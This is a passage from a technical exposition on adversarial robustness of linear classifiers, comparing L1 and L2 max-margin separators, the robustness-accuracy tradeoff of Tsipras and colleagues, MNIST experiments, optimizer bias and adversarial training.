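With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, one weak coordinate gives the right label 51.6% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong on about 3 inputs in 100,000, compared with 5,000 in 100,000 for the classifier e1, which reads only the first coordinate.

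If an attacker moves every weak coordinate by 0.08 against the label, less than a tenth of its standard deviation, the mean of the average goes from 0.04y to −0.04y. The averaging classifier is then right on about 3 inputs in 100,000. Its weights are 1/10,000 each, so its L1 norm is 1 and its median L-infinity radius is 0.04. The radius of e1 is 1 wherever e1 is correct.

Against L2 attacks, the order reverses and the averaging classifier is more robust. Its L2 norm is 0.01, so its median L2 radius is 4, compared with 1 for e1.

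### A limit for every classifier

Perhaps a cleverer classifier could use the weak coordinates when they are trustworthy and fall back on the first one when they are not. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p)

under an L-infinity attack of size 2η or more. With p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate is at most 76%. At δ = 0.05 the bound is 95%, which e1 attains.

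The proof uses one fixed attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak coordinate and leaves the first unchanged. After the attack, the weak coordinates of an input with label +1 have the same distribution as those of a clean input with label −1. The first coordinate is +1 with probability p when the label is +1, and with probability 1 − p when the label is −1. Among inputs whose first coordinate is +1, attacked inputs with label +1 therefore have the same distribution as clean inputs with label −1, but the classifier has to answer +1 to be right on the attacked inputs and −1 to be right on the clean ones.

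Let e be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose first coordinate is wrong, and f its error rate on the rest. Then

clean error = (1 − p)e + pf,
accuracy under this attack = pe + (1 − p)f.

If p is at least 1/2, the second line is at most p/(1 − p) times the first, which proves the theorem. The argument holds for any classifier, linear or not, and for any amount of training data.

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, points out that the result also doesn't require Gaussian coordinates. It holds whenever some allowed perturbation swaps the two classes' distributions of the other coordinates while leaving the first coordinate unchanged. Any classifier with clean accuracy above p then has accuracy below p under attack.

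The theorem depends on the first coordinate being unreliable. As p approaches 1, the bound becomes vacuous for any fixed δ, and at p = 1, e1 is perfect with and without an attack. At p = 0.999, the conflict affects only the last 0.1% of clean accuracy.

The answer also depends on what counts as an error. Someone who knew the distribution, but not that an attack had taken place, would rationally bet against the original label of a typical attacked input at odds of about four trillion to one. The classifier's prediction counts as an error only because the definition of robust accuracy keeps the original label after a shift of 0.08. Liu separates perturbations that change the true class from those that do not. For images, it is usually natural to say that the class has not changed, because people still see the same object, but in the Gaussian example this is purely a stipulation.

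Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that no classifier can be both robust and very accurate in the example, whereas many researchers assume that humans are both on ordinary images. They respond that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that standard training may still rely on brittle features even when a robust and accurate classifier exists.

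Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that when the classifier may take any shape, robustness to attacks of size ε moves its boundary by a distance of order at most √ε, or ε if the most accurate classifier is regular enough. This is compatible with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, who count errors instead of measuring how far the boundary moves, and whose bound starts only at ε = 2η. Well below that size, robustness and accuracy conflict little in this example too, since the averaging classifier still gets 98% of inputs right at ε = 0.02.

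### Weight that more data removes, and weight that it doesn't

The L2 separator put weight on pure-noise coordinates because of chance correlations in a small sample, and that weight did not improve accuracy on new inputs. Those correlations disappear with unlimited data.

The most accurate classifier uses weakly informative coordinates, unlike pure noise, even when the distribution is known exactly. For two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and a common covariance matrix Σ, that classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, as *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) notes. If the coordinates are independent, a coordinate's weight is zero only when its entry in μ is zero.

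The most accurate classifier in the example of Tsipras and colleagues is linear, even though the first coordinate isn't Gaussian. It sums the log-odds from each coordinate, which gives a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 on the first coordinate and 2η = 0.08 on each of the others. It misclassifies about 1 input in 100,000. The weak coordinates account for 99.6% of the L1 norm of its weights, and its median L-infinity radius is 0.043.

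The table shows how sample size affects the classifier whose weights are the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training points, which is the direction of gradient descent's first step. The noise columns use the signal-plus-noise model with a = σ = 1 and 10,000 noise coordinates. The weak-signal columns use the example above.

| Training points | Noise: accuracy | Noise: median radius | Weak signals: accuracy | Weak signals: median radius |
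|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 0.0013 | 94% | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 84% | 0.012 | almost 100% | 0.042 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.11 | almost 100% | 0.042 |
| unlimited | 100% | 1 | almost 100% | 0.042 |

As the training set grows, the radius doubles and then stops growing if the many coordinates are weakly informative, whereas with pure noise it keeps growing until it reaches that of e1. The early improvement with weak signals also comes from averaging out noise, because with 100 points the sampling error in each weak weight is 0.1, more than twice the true mean of 0.04. More data reduces the fragility caused by sampling error but not the fragility caused by the weak signals themselves, and a real data set can easily contain both.

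A coordinate counts as weak here only if its signal is small compared with the attack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a Gaussian model in which a typical coordinate has a mean of size about 1 and noise with a standard deviation of up to order d^(1/4). For large d, the mean can be small relative to the noise. But the attacks in the model are no larger than 1/4, so they cannot reverse a typical coordinate's mean, and with enough data the average of yᵢxᵢ gives a robust classifier.

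Schmidt and colleagues show that robust accuracy can require far more data than clean accuracy. In their model, a single training point gives 99% clean accuracy, but 99% accuracy under an attack of fixed size takes on the order of √d points. They also prove that no learning method, linear or otherwise, can do much better than 50% under attack with fewer than order √d / log d points. A shortage of data causes this failure, but it does not explain why the averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues is vulnerable.

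More training data can widen the gap in clean error between robust and standard classifiers. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove this for Gaussian and Bernoulli models under L-infinity attack. The result makes sense if a standard method learns to use weak coordinates that a robust method must ignore.

Attacks also transfer between classifiers better when the many coordinates are weakly informative than when they are pure noise. Tsipras and colleagues remark that classifiers trained on independent samples all rely on the same weak coordinates, so an attack that shifts those coordinates against the label works on all of them. When the coordinates are pure noise, the signs of their weights are unrelated from one sample to the next. In the signal-plus-noise model with σ = 0.1, the attack of size 0.02 that defeats one L2 separator lowers the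 score of another, trained on a different sample, by only about 0.01, from a mean of 0.5.

None of this makes accuracy and robustness conflict under every norm. For L2 attacks on two equally common Gaussian classes with equal spread in all directions, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* finds no conflict at all. Among linear classifiers the reason takes one line. The accuracy under attack increases with

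(w·μ − ε‖w‖₂)/‖w‖₂ = w·μ/‖w‖₂ − ε,

so the attack subtracts the same constant for every w, and the best direction stays the same. An L-infinity attack puts ‖w‖₁ in the numerator instead, which penalises directions that spread their weight.

### How the norm decides between them

The second theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers a trained classifier, the soft-margin support vector machine, which minimises the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s) averaged over all inputs, where s is the score. If the L2 norm of the weights is fixed at 1, η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, the minimiser has a clean accuracy above 99% and an accuracy below 1% under attacks of size 2η or more. If training instead minimises the loss under attack, the resulting classifier has accuracy p with and without an attack, for any attack size from 2η up to 1. Both results are for the full distribution, so sampling noise does not affect them.

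With η = 0.04 and d = 10,000, the first condition holds exactly. The averaging classifier with L2 norm 1 has weights of 0.01, and its score has mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Scores below 1 are rare, so the average hinge loss is less than 0.0004. For e1, the score is 1 on 95% of inputs and −1 on the rest, so the average hinge loss is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. Tsipras and colleagues show that even when a classifier mixes the two to minimize the loss, at least half of its squared L2 norm must go to the weak coordinates. Since there are 10,000 of them, they get at least 99% of the L1 norm.

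With the L1 norm fixed at 1 instead, the loss of e1 is still 0.10. The averaging classifier's weights shrink from 0.01 to 0.0001, its mean score drops from 4 to 0.04, and its loss rises to 0.96.

Among weight vectors with an L1 norm of at most 1, e1 has the lowest mean hinge loss. The hinge loss is at least 1 − s, so the mean loss is at least 1 minus the mean score. The mean score is a weighted sum of the means of yxⱼ, which are 0.9 for the first coordinate and 0.04 for the others. It therefore cannot exceed 0.9, and the mean loss cannot be less than 0.10.

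This result holds only when the L1 budget is tight. If the L1 norm may be as large as 100, the averaging classifier is allowed and still has a loss of 0.0004, whereas every multiple of e1 has a loss of at least 0.10. An L1-penalized classifier therefore uses the first coordinate alone only if the penalty is strong enough, and its error rate is then 5%.

### Adding features in regression

Ribeiro and Schön adapt this example to regression. The output y is a standard Gaussian, and each feature has mean y/√m and variance 1/m. Their predictor has m equal weights, with an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of √m.

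Ribeiro and Schön also show exactly how an attack enters the squared error. An attack of size ε turns an error of r at a given input into

(|r| + ε‖w‖*)²,

where ‖w‖* is again the dual norm. Applying the formula with ε = 0.1 gives the following mean squared errors.

| Features | Clean | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 1.17 |
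| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 100 |

The first few extra features help even under the L-infinity attack, because they remove more error than the attack adds through them. By 100 features, the predictor does worse under that attack than one that always predicts zero, which has a mean squared error of 1.

Here the predictor is given in advance, but Ribeiro and Schön ran a simulation in which it is learned from data. For each data point, they drew 20 hidden Gaussian variables and set the output to a linear function of them plus noise of variance 0.1. The model's inputs were m noisy linear mixtures of the hidden variables, divided by √m to keep their Euclidean length roughly constant as m grows. They fitted 200 training points with the minimum-L2-norm solution, varied m, and repeated the experiment ten times with attacks of size 0.1.

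Once there were more features than training points, adding features kept lowering the clean error and the error under L2 attack, but the error under L-infinity attack rose in proportion to the number of features, m. The inputs are divided by √m, which multiplies the fitted weights by √m. The L2 norm of the weights would otherwise fall roughly like 1/√m, so it levels off, while the L1 norm grows like √m. The error under L-infinity attack is dominated by the square of the L1 norm, which grows like m.

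But much of this effect comes from the rescaling. When Ribeiro and Schön instead divided the inputs by √(log m), which keeps the largest coordinate roughly constant, the error under L-infinity attack stayed about level. They call pairing Euclidean scaling with an L-infinity attack a mismatch, and say it occurs in influential examples, including that of Tsipras and colleagues.

The criticism applies strongly to their own weak-feature example, where a typical value among the 10,000 features is about 0.014 and an attack of 0.1 is seven times as large. It seems less damaging to the classification example, where every weak coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the attack is 0.08. Adding more weak coordinates with the same η leaves the averaging classifier's median radius at 0.04. Claims that robustness must get worse as dimension grows need a stated scaling, though the gap between 0.04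 and 1 can be claimed without one.

Ribeiro and Schön also tried penalties on the weights, with the inputs again divided by √m. Under an L2 penalty of any strength, the L1 norm of the weights grew with the number of features. Under an L1 penalty of fixed strength, it shrank to zero when there were enough features. A model whose weights are all zero ignores its inputs, so attacks can't change its output, but it can't make useful predictions either.

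### Fives and sevens

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST, using linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2. They trained one classifier normally and one on attacked images.

| Training | Clean accuracy, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images | L1 norm of weights |
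|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.4% | 15.0% | 41.1 |
| On attacked images | 94.1% | 74.7% | 13.7 |

The table gives clean accuracy on training images because the published test figures are unreliable. The paper lists 92.10% for standard training and 70.05% for training on attacked images. The second figure is impossible because it is lower than the same classifier's accuracy under attack. Another version of the table swaps the two figures.

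An attack of size 0.2 lowers the standard classifier's score by 0.2 × 41.1, or about 8.2, and the other's by 2.7. The norms depend on the scale of the weights, so they aren't proof on their own, but the accuracies under attack are consistent with them.

A weight wⱼ adds wⱼ times the mean of yxⱼ to the average score, and the attack subtracts ε|wⱼ|. Under attack, a pixel should therefore help only if the size of that mean, which Tsipras and colleagues call its correlation with the label, is at least ε. The classifier trained on attacked images followed this pattern and put no weight on pixels whose correlation was below a threshold, whereas the standard classifier put weight even on pixels with very small correlations.

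They then applied the threshold by hand, training a standard classifier on only the pixels most correlated with the label. As they added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. With few enough pixels, the standard classifier was more robust than the one trained on attacked images. For a linear problem like this one, robustness seems to have depended mostly on choosing the right coordinates.

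Some of the weight on faint pixels may reflect chance rather than real information. Tsipras and colleagues note that N tosses of a fair coin typically leave an imbalance of order √N between heads and tails, and that a standard classifier will tend to use such chance imbalances too. MNIST has about 11,700 training images of these two digits, so a pixel with no true correlation would typically show a correlation below 0.01. Correlations between roughly 0.03 and 0.2 are therefore probably real and still too weak to remain useful under the attack. But the experiment doesn't separate them from the accidental ones, and a classifier with 784 weights can also combine pixels to fit individual images.

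## When is the L2 max-margin separator as good or better?

The L1 max-margin separator always has the largest L-infinity radius on the training points, so the L2 max-margin separator can at best tie with it there. This guarantee does not extend to fresh points. On some data, the L2 separator's radius on fresh points is close to the best possible, and on some data it is larger than the L1 separator's.

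### Noise that no other point shares

In the signal-plus-noise model, every input has noise in all D noise coordinates. Suppose instead that each point has m private noise coordinates, which are zero at every other point. The first coordinate is still ay, and each private coordinate is either σ or −σ. Collections of text come close to this, since many documents contain a few words that appear in no other document.

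The inner product of yᵢxᵢ with itself is now exactly a² + mσ², and with the vector of any other training point it is exactly a². The multipliers of the L2 separator are therefore exactly equal:

α = 1/(na² + mσ²).

All n points contribute to the first weight, which is naα. Only one point contributes to each private weight, which has magnitude ασ. The training points have nm private coordinates between them, so the L1 norm is α(na + nmσ). At a fresh point the private noise falls on coordinates with zero weight, and the score is exactly na²α. Dividing gives

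test radius = na²/(na + nmσ) = a²/(a + mσ).

The number of training points does not affect the separator's robustness, because each added point gives an attacker m more weights to exploit but also increases the signal weight in proportion. The separator also classifies every unseen point correctly, however large σ is.

With a = 1, σ = 0.1, n = 100 and m = 100, the training points again have 10,000 noise coordinates in total. The test radius is 1/11, or 0.091, compared with 0.012 when every point has noise in all 10,000 coordinates. If every point had noise in all nm coordinates, the radius would fall roughly like 1/√n as n grew.

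The single-coordinate separator e1 has radius a, which is larger than this stable radius by a factor of 1 + mσ/a, or 11 in this example. The L1 separator is usually e1 here. Every private entry in the unweighted average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ has size σ/n, so by the certificate derived earlier, e1 is the unique L1 solution whenever σ/n is below a.

If σ/n is above a, the L1 separator spreads all its weight over the private coordinates and gives the signal none. Its training radius is σ/n, but its score at every fresh point is zero, so it makes no prediction there. For example, with a = 1, σ = 10, m = 1 and n = 5, the L1 separator has a training radius of 2 and the L2 separator has one of 1.9, but on fresh points the L2 separator is always right and has a radius of 0.09. With these values of a, σ and m, the L2 separator's advantage disappears once there are more than ten training points.

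### Gradient descent against adaptive methods

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) shows that adaptive methods such as Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp can generalise much worse than gradient descent. In its construction, labels are positive with probability p, slightly above one half. The first coordinate equals the label, and the next two equal 1 at every point. Each point also has five private coordinates, reserved for it alone. A positive point has a 1 in one of them, and a negative point has a 1 in all five.

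Training starts from zero weights and minimises the squared loss. Let s be the vector of signs of y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ. Wilson and colleagues prove that if some multiple of s fits every training label exactly, all three adaptive methods converge to it. As long as the weights are a multiple of s, the gradient is a multiple of y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ. The adaptive methods rescale each entry of the gradient, leaving only its sign, so the next weights are also a multiple of s.

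When positive labels are in the majority, s meets the condition. It gives w·x = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 at a positive training point and −1 + 2 − 5 = −4 at a negative one. The reserved coordinates of a fresh point have zero weight, so w·x is 3 for a positive point and 1 for a negative one. The adaptive solution therefore labels every fresh point positive, with an error rate of 1 − p, just under one half.

Gradient descent reaches the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm. Here, that fit is also the L2 max-margin separator, because every training point has a positive multiplier. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) corrected two errors in the original formula for the separator's weights and showed that the separator classifies every new point correctly once the training sample contains both classes.

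Khoury also computed the L-infinity radii. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of positive and negative training points. The adaptive solution has a score of 3 at a fresh positive point and an L1 norm of 3 + n₊ + 5n₋, so its radius there is

3/(3 + n₊ + 5n₋).

For the gradient-descent solution, the radius at a fresh positive point is

(8n₊n₋ + 15n₊ − n₋)/(32n₊n₋ + 20n₊ + 4n₋),

and at a fresh negative point it is

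(8n₊n₋ − 5n₊ + 3n₋)/(32n₊n₋ + 20n₊ + 4n₋).

The proof assumes that n₊ is more than a fifth of n₋. The table evaluates the formulas for samples that are 60% positive.

| Training points | Adaptive, positive points | Gradient descent, positive points | Gradient descent, negative points | e1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.257 | 0.243 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 1 |

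Both gradient-descent radii tend to 1/4, which follows from the private-noise formula a²/(a + mσ). In large samples, the multipliers of the positive and negative points have the same total size, even if the classes are unequal, and the weights on the two constant coordinates vanish. The effective number of private coordinates, m, is then the average of 1 and 5, which is 3. With a = σ = 1, the formula gives 1/4.

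The adaptive solution loses its robustness because it gives a coordinate that helps at only one training point as much weight as one that helps at all of them, so the weights on single-point coordinates soon make up nearly all of the L1 norm.

Khoury remarks that one might have expected a solution with a small L-infinity norm to resist L-infinity attacks. The optimizer table given earlier pairs it with L1 attacks instead, and the numbers agree. At a fresh positive point, an attacker with an L1 limit needs a total change of 3 to defeat the adaptive solution and only about 1 to defeat the gradient-descent one. Against L2 attacks, the radius tends to 1 for gradient descent and to zero for the adaptive solution. (The identity gives 3/√(3 + n₊ + 5n₋) for the adaptive solution. Khoury's printed formula is somewhat larger, because the proof is inconsistent about the five private coordinates of a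 negative point, but it shrinks at the same rate.)

Neither method finds e1. Khoury notes that gradient descent cannot, because e1 is not a combination of the training inputs. The L1 max-margin separator does find e1. The certificate applies because the plain average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ has 1 as its first entry, and all its other entries are smaller once both classes are present. The construction is therefore good evidence for preferring gradient descent to adaptive methods, but not for preferring the L2 separator to the L1 separator.

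### A signal spread over every coordinate

So far the signal has lain along one coordinate axis. We now rotate the signal-plus-noise data so that the signal lies along u = (1, …, 1)/√d, where d = D + 1. Each input is then ayu plus Gaussian noise perpendicular to u. A difference in overall brightness between two classes of images would be a signal of this kind.

The classifier with weights u reads the signal perfectly. Its score is a everywhere, but its L1 norm is √d, so its L-infinity radius is only a/√d. No linear classifier has a larger median radius on fresh points. The mean score of a weight vector w is

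(a/√d)(w₁ + … + w_d) ≤ (a/√d)‖w‖₁,

and the median score equals the mean because the noise is symmetric. With a = 1 and d = 10,001, the limit is 0.01. Before the rotation, e1 had a radius of 1.

The L2 max-margin method is rotation invariant, so its separator turns with the data and keeps its accuracy and L2 radii. At σ = 0.1 and n = 100, each weight is now the sum of a signal part of 0.005 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005. The L1 norm is about 58 and the median score is still 0.5, so the median L-infinity radius is 0.0086. That is 86% of the best possible value, compared with about 1% before the rotation. The percentage rose because the best possible radius fell far more than the separator's own, which was 0.012 before.

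The L1 separator now does worse than the L2 separator on fresh points. With 100 training points, it has at most 100 nonzero weights. When these are scaled to an L1 norm of 1, their L2 norm is at least 0.1, so the noise in the separator's score has a standard deviation of at least about 0.01. Its mean score is at most 0.01, so its accuracy is at most about Φ(1), or 84%, while the L2 separator's is Φ(10). If an attacker moves every coordinate by 0.005, the L2 separator is still right on almost all inputs, while the L1 separator is right on at most 69%.

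The L1 separator still has the larger training radius, as it must: about 0.03 or more, compared with 0.017 for the L2 separator. It achieves this by relying on a few coordinates whose noise happens to agree with the labels of the 100 training points. The L2 separator averages over all 10,001 coordinates, which is the right approach when each carries the same small share of the signal.

More generally, the L1 separator's accuracy is at most about Φ((a/σ)√(n/d)) when n is much smaller than d, while the L2 separator's accuracy is about Φ((a/σ)²√(n/d)). The L2 separator is therefore more accurate whenever a is clearly larger than σ.

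### Many informative coordinates, few in each input

A sparse separator can also fail when each input is nonzero in only a few of the informative coordinates. Suppose each input has three coordinates, two equal to y and one equal to 0. The weights (1, 1, 1) classify every such input correctly. The training set contains one point that is nonzero in coordinates 1 and 2 and another that is nonzero in coordinates 1 and 3.

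The L1 max-margin separator is (1, 0, 0), because one weight covers both points, and its training radius is 1. The L2 separator is (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), and its training radius is 3/4. On a new point that uses coordinates 2 and 3, the L1 separator gives a score of zero, while the L2 separator gives a score of 2/3 and a radius of 1/2.

The same thing can happen on a large scale when thousands of words are each informative about a document's topic but any one document contains only a few of them. The L1 separator doesn't need to put weight on an informative word if other words already account for the training documents that contain it.

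### What the generalisation bounds compare

A broader but rougher comparison from learning theory uses the Rademacher complexity of a set of classifiers. To define it, we assign each training point a random sign and find the classifier in the set whose scores agree best with those signs on average. The complexity is the expected value of this best agreement. If it is small, no classifier in the set can do much better on the training data than on fresh data.

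Adversarial Rademacher complexity uses the score under the worst perturbation in place of the ordinary score. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, showed that for linear classifiers under L-infinity attack, it is never smaller than the ordinary complexity and must grow as a power of the dimension if the weights are bounded in any Lp norm other than L1.

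Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to attacks in every Lr norm. For L-infinity attacks of size ε and weights with an Lp norm of at most W, their result is

adversarial complexity ≤ ordinary complexity + (εW/(2√n)) d^(1−1/p).

The factor d^(1−1/p) is 1 for p = 1 and √d for p = 2. The attack lowers every score by ε‖w‖₁, which adds −ε‖w‖₁ times the average of the random signs to the agreement with those signs. This average is typically of size 1/√n. When it is negative, a vector with a large L1 norm gives the best agreement, and a bound of W on the L2 norm allows an L1 norm of up to W√d.

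Awasthi and colleagues also prove a lower bound that contains the same extra term, smaller only by a factor of √2, so the dependence on dimension is not an artefact of the proof. For an Lr attack and an Lp norm on the weights, the exponent of the dimension is 1 − 1/r − 1/p, or zero if that is negative. They conclude that p should be between 1 and the dual exponent of r, which leaves only the L1 norm for L-infinity attacks.

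Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out that this advice treats W as fixed. W must be large enough for the set to contain a good classifier, and how large depends on the norm. If all d entries of the labelling vector w* have size about 1, its L1 norm is about d and its L2 norm only about √d. The L1 constraint then needs a W about √d times larger, which cancels the factor of √d it saves when W is fixed.

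They assume that w* labels every input correctly even under attack. For the separators with the largest margin under attack, their bounds on the error rate under attack are, up to constants and a term common to both,

L1: ‖w*‖₁ (max‖x‖∞ √(log d) + ε)/√n,
L2: ‖w*‖₂ (max‖x‖₂ + ε√d)/√n,

where the maxima run over the training inputs. The proof works only if w* is long enough to give every attacked point a score of at least 1, a condition missing from the theorem as stated. Rescaling w* changes both expressions by the same factor, so the comparison between them survives.

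### Sparse and dense, with and without an attack

Tsilivis and colleagues evaluate the bounds for vectors whose nonzero entries have size about 1. A dense vector has about d such entries, and a k-sparse vector has about k. The table leaves out the common factor 1/√n.

| Labelling vector | Inputs | L1 bound | L2 bound | Favoured at ε = 0 | Favoured as ε grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd | L2, by a logarithmic factor | about equal |
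| k-sparse | dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) | L1 if k is small | L1 |
| dense | k-sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd | L2 | L2 |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) | about equal | L1 |

The signal-plus-noise model belongs in the second row, with k = 1. The third row clearly favours the L2 separator, as in the example with three coordinates. With an attack, both of its bounds contain the term εd. We assume that w* withstands the attack, so ε is at most the L-infinity radius of w*. With k-sparse inputs, the scores of w* are at most of order k and its L1 norm is of order d, so ε is at most of order k/d. The term εd is then at most of order k, which is smaller than √(kd), so the L2 bound is still much better.

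In the last row, ε can be as large as order 1 because w* has an L1 norm of only about k. The attack term in the L2 bound exceeds the other term once ε is above about √(k/d), which is about 0.03 for k = 10 and d = 10,000. An attack therefore separates the two otherwise similar methods most when both the labelling and the inputs are sparse.

These upper bounds suggest an ordering but don't prove one, because the separator with the larger bound can still have the smaller error. The bounds can also be too loose to constrain the error rate. With d = 512 and n = 1,024, for example, d/√n is 16, but an error rate is never more than 1. The matching lower bounds of Yin et al. and Awasthi et al. don't prove the ordering either, because they apply to the whole set of classifiers, and the separator that training selects may do much better than the worst classifier in that set.

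The sparsity pattern misses much of what determines how the two separators compare. The rotated data are dense in both respects, so the bounds predict a difference of only a logarithmic factor, but the L2 separator classifies fresh points almost perfectly while the L1 separator gets at least 16% of them wrong.

### The linear simulations

Tsilivis and colleagues tested the four cases with 512 coordinates and between 64 and 1,024 training points. The labelling vector and the inputs each had either 512 nonzero entries or an average of 4. They compared coordinate descent, gradient descent, and gradient descent on a model whose weights are each a difference of two squares. The third method, like coordinate descent, favours a small L1 norm.

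For each training set, they first ran coordinate descent without an attack to estimate ε*, the largest training L-infinity radius of any separator. They then trained every method both on the original inputs and on inputs under the worst perturbation of size ε*/4. They measured accuracy on the training points minus accuracy on fresh points, using the same attack in testing as in training. Training accuracy was at or near 100%, so this gap is essentially the error rate on fresh points.

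With a dense labelling vector and dense inputs, gradient descent and coordinate descent had similar gaps without an attack. Under attack, the gap was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent when there were few training points, although the bounds had predicted rough equality. With a 4-sparse labelling vector and dense inputs, coordinate descent was ahead even without an attack, and its lead grew under attack.

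When the labelling vector was dense and the inputs were 4-sparse, gradient descent clearly outperformed coordinate descent without an attack and could still do so under attack. Coordinate descent also did not beat gradient descent under attack, on average over the sample sizes, when the labelling vector was dense and the inputs had on the order of log d nonzero entries. This is the best experimental support for the third row of the table.

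The agreement only partly tests the theory. When the inputs are Gaussian, some fresh points lie arbitrarily close to the true boundary, so no labelling vector withstands an attack of fixed size, however small, on every point, and the assumption behind the bounds fails. The dense-dense result is also the opposite of the result in the rotated example, plausibly because the classes are closer together in the simulation. All points in the rotated data are far from the true boundary in Euclidean distance, which suits the L2 separator, whereas many simulated points are close to it.

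The advantage of coordinate descent also depends on the size of the attack. It grew as ε rose from zero to ε*/4, but it has to vanish by ε*, because every separator that withstands an attack of that size on the training points is equally good for all the methods. For dense labelling vectors and dense inputs, after training with ε = ε*/2, gradient descent made fewer errors than coordinate descent on unperturbed fresh points but more on perturbed ones.

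## Does adversarial training recover the sparse separator?

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst perturbation of each training input within a chosen size ε. For neural networks, the search for that perturbation is the expensive part. For linear classifiers it costs nothing, because the worst L-infinity perturbation lowers every score by ε‖w‖₁. If point i has score sᵢ, the exponential loss under attack is

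Σ e^(−sᵢ + ε‖w‖₁) = e^(ε‖w‖₁) · Σ e^(−sᵢ).

The log of this adversarial loss is the log of the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training is equivalent to minimizing the log of the ordinary loss with an L1 penalty on w.

An L1 penalty on the loss itself always keeps the weights finite, because the loss falls exponentially as they grow while the penalty rises in proportion to them. An L1 penalty on the log of the loss may not. Once the weights are large, the log of the loss also changes roughly in proportion to their size, so increasing them further either keeps lowering the total or never does. Which of these happens depends on whether the perturbation size is below or above ε*, the largest training L-infinity radius of any separator. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that below ε* the adversarial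 loss can approach zero but has no finite minimiser. Above ε* it has one, and adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an L1 penalty of some strength.

### Gradient descent still minimises the L2 norm

The L1 term might suggest that training finds the L1 max-margin separator. But below ε*, the loss tends to zero along every separator that withstands ε, so the training method again decides between them. Li and colleagues show that gradient descent converges in direction to the solution of

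minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to sᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every training point.

The separator found by adversarial training is the L2 max-margin separator for the data set with each training point replaced by a cube that extends ε in both directions along each coordinate axis. It also minimises ‖w‖₂ + η‖w‖₁ under the ordinary constraints sᵢ ≥ 1, for some η that depends on ε. Its training radius is at least ε, and the separator approaches the L1 max-margin separator as ε approaches ε*.

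Tsilivis and colleagues extend the result to steepest descent in any norm, with infinitesimal steps. The method's norm replaces ‖w‖₂ in the problem above. For coordinate descent, that norm is L1. The attack lowers every separator's margin per unit of L1 norm by ε, so coordinate descent tends toward the separator with the largest L1 margin with or without the attack.

The same cancellation happens when gradient descent trains against L2 attacks. Li and colleagues show that the limit is still the ordinary L2 max-margin separator. The attack only speeds up convergence, and with ε close enough to its maximum, the error in direction shrinks polynomially rather than logarithmically in the number of steps. On signal-plus-noise data, training against L2 attacks therefore produces the separator that fails under L-infinity attacks.

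### Small weights become exactly zero

With gradient descent and L-infinity attacks, the two norms differ, and the attack changes the solution. Let αᵢ ≥ 0 be the multipliers of the constraints, A their sum, and v the weighted average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ with weights αᵢ/A. At the solution, the gradient of ½‖w‖₂² has to balance the gradients of the constraints, which gives

w = A(v − εs),

where sⱼ is the sign of wⱼ if wⱼ is nonzero and some number between −1 and 1 otherwise. A positive weight therefore equals A(vⱼ − ε), which requires vⱼ > ε. A negative weight requires vⱼ < −ε. If |vⱼ| is at most ε, the weight is zero. In other words, adversarial training takes an average of the training data, moves every entry toward zero by ε, and stops at zero.

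The best linear classifier described earlier for two Gaussian classes has the same form, with the true class mean in place of v. Because of the term εs, w is no longer a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent can reach e1.

In the signal-plus-noise model, the first entry of v equals a for any choice of multipliers. For each noise coordinate j, let gⱼ again be the unweighted average of yᵢxᵢⱼ over i. If ε < a and every |gⱼ| ≤ ε, the solution is a multiple of e₁.

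To prove this, average the constraints over the training points:

aw₁ + Σ gⱼwⱼ − ε|w₁| − ε Σ |wⱼ| ≥ 1,

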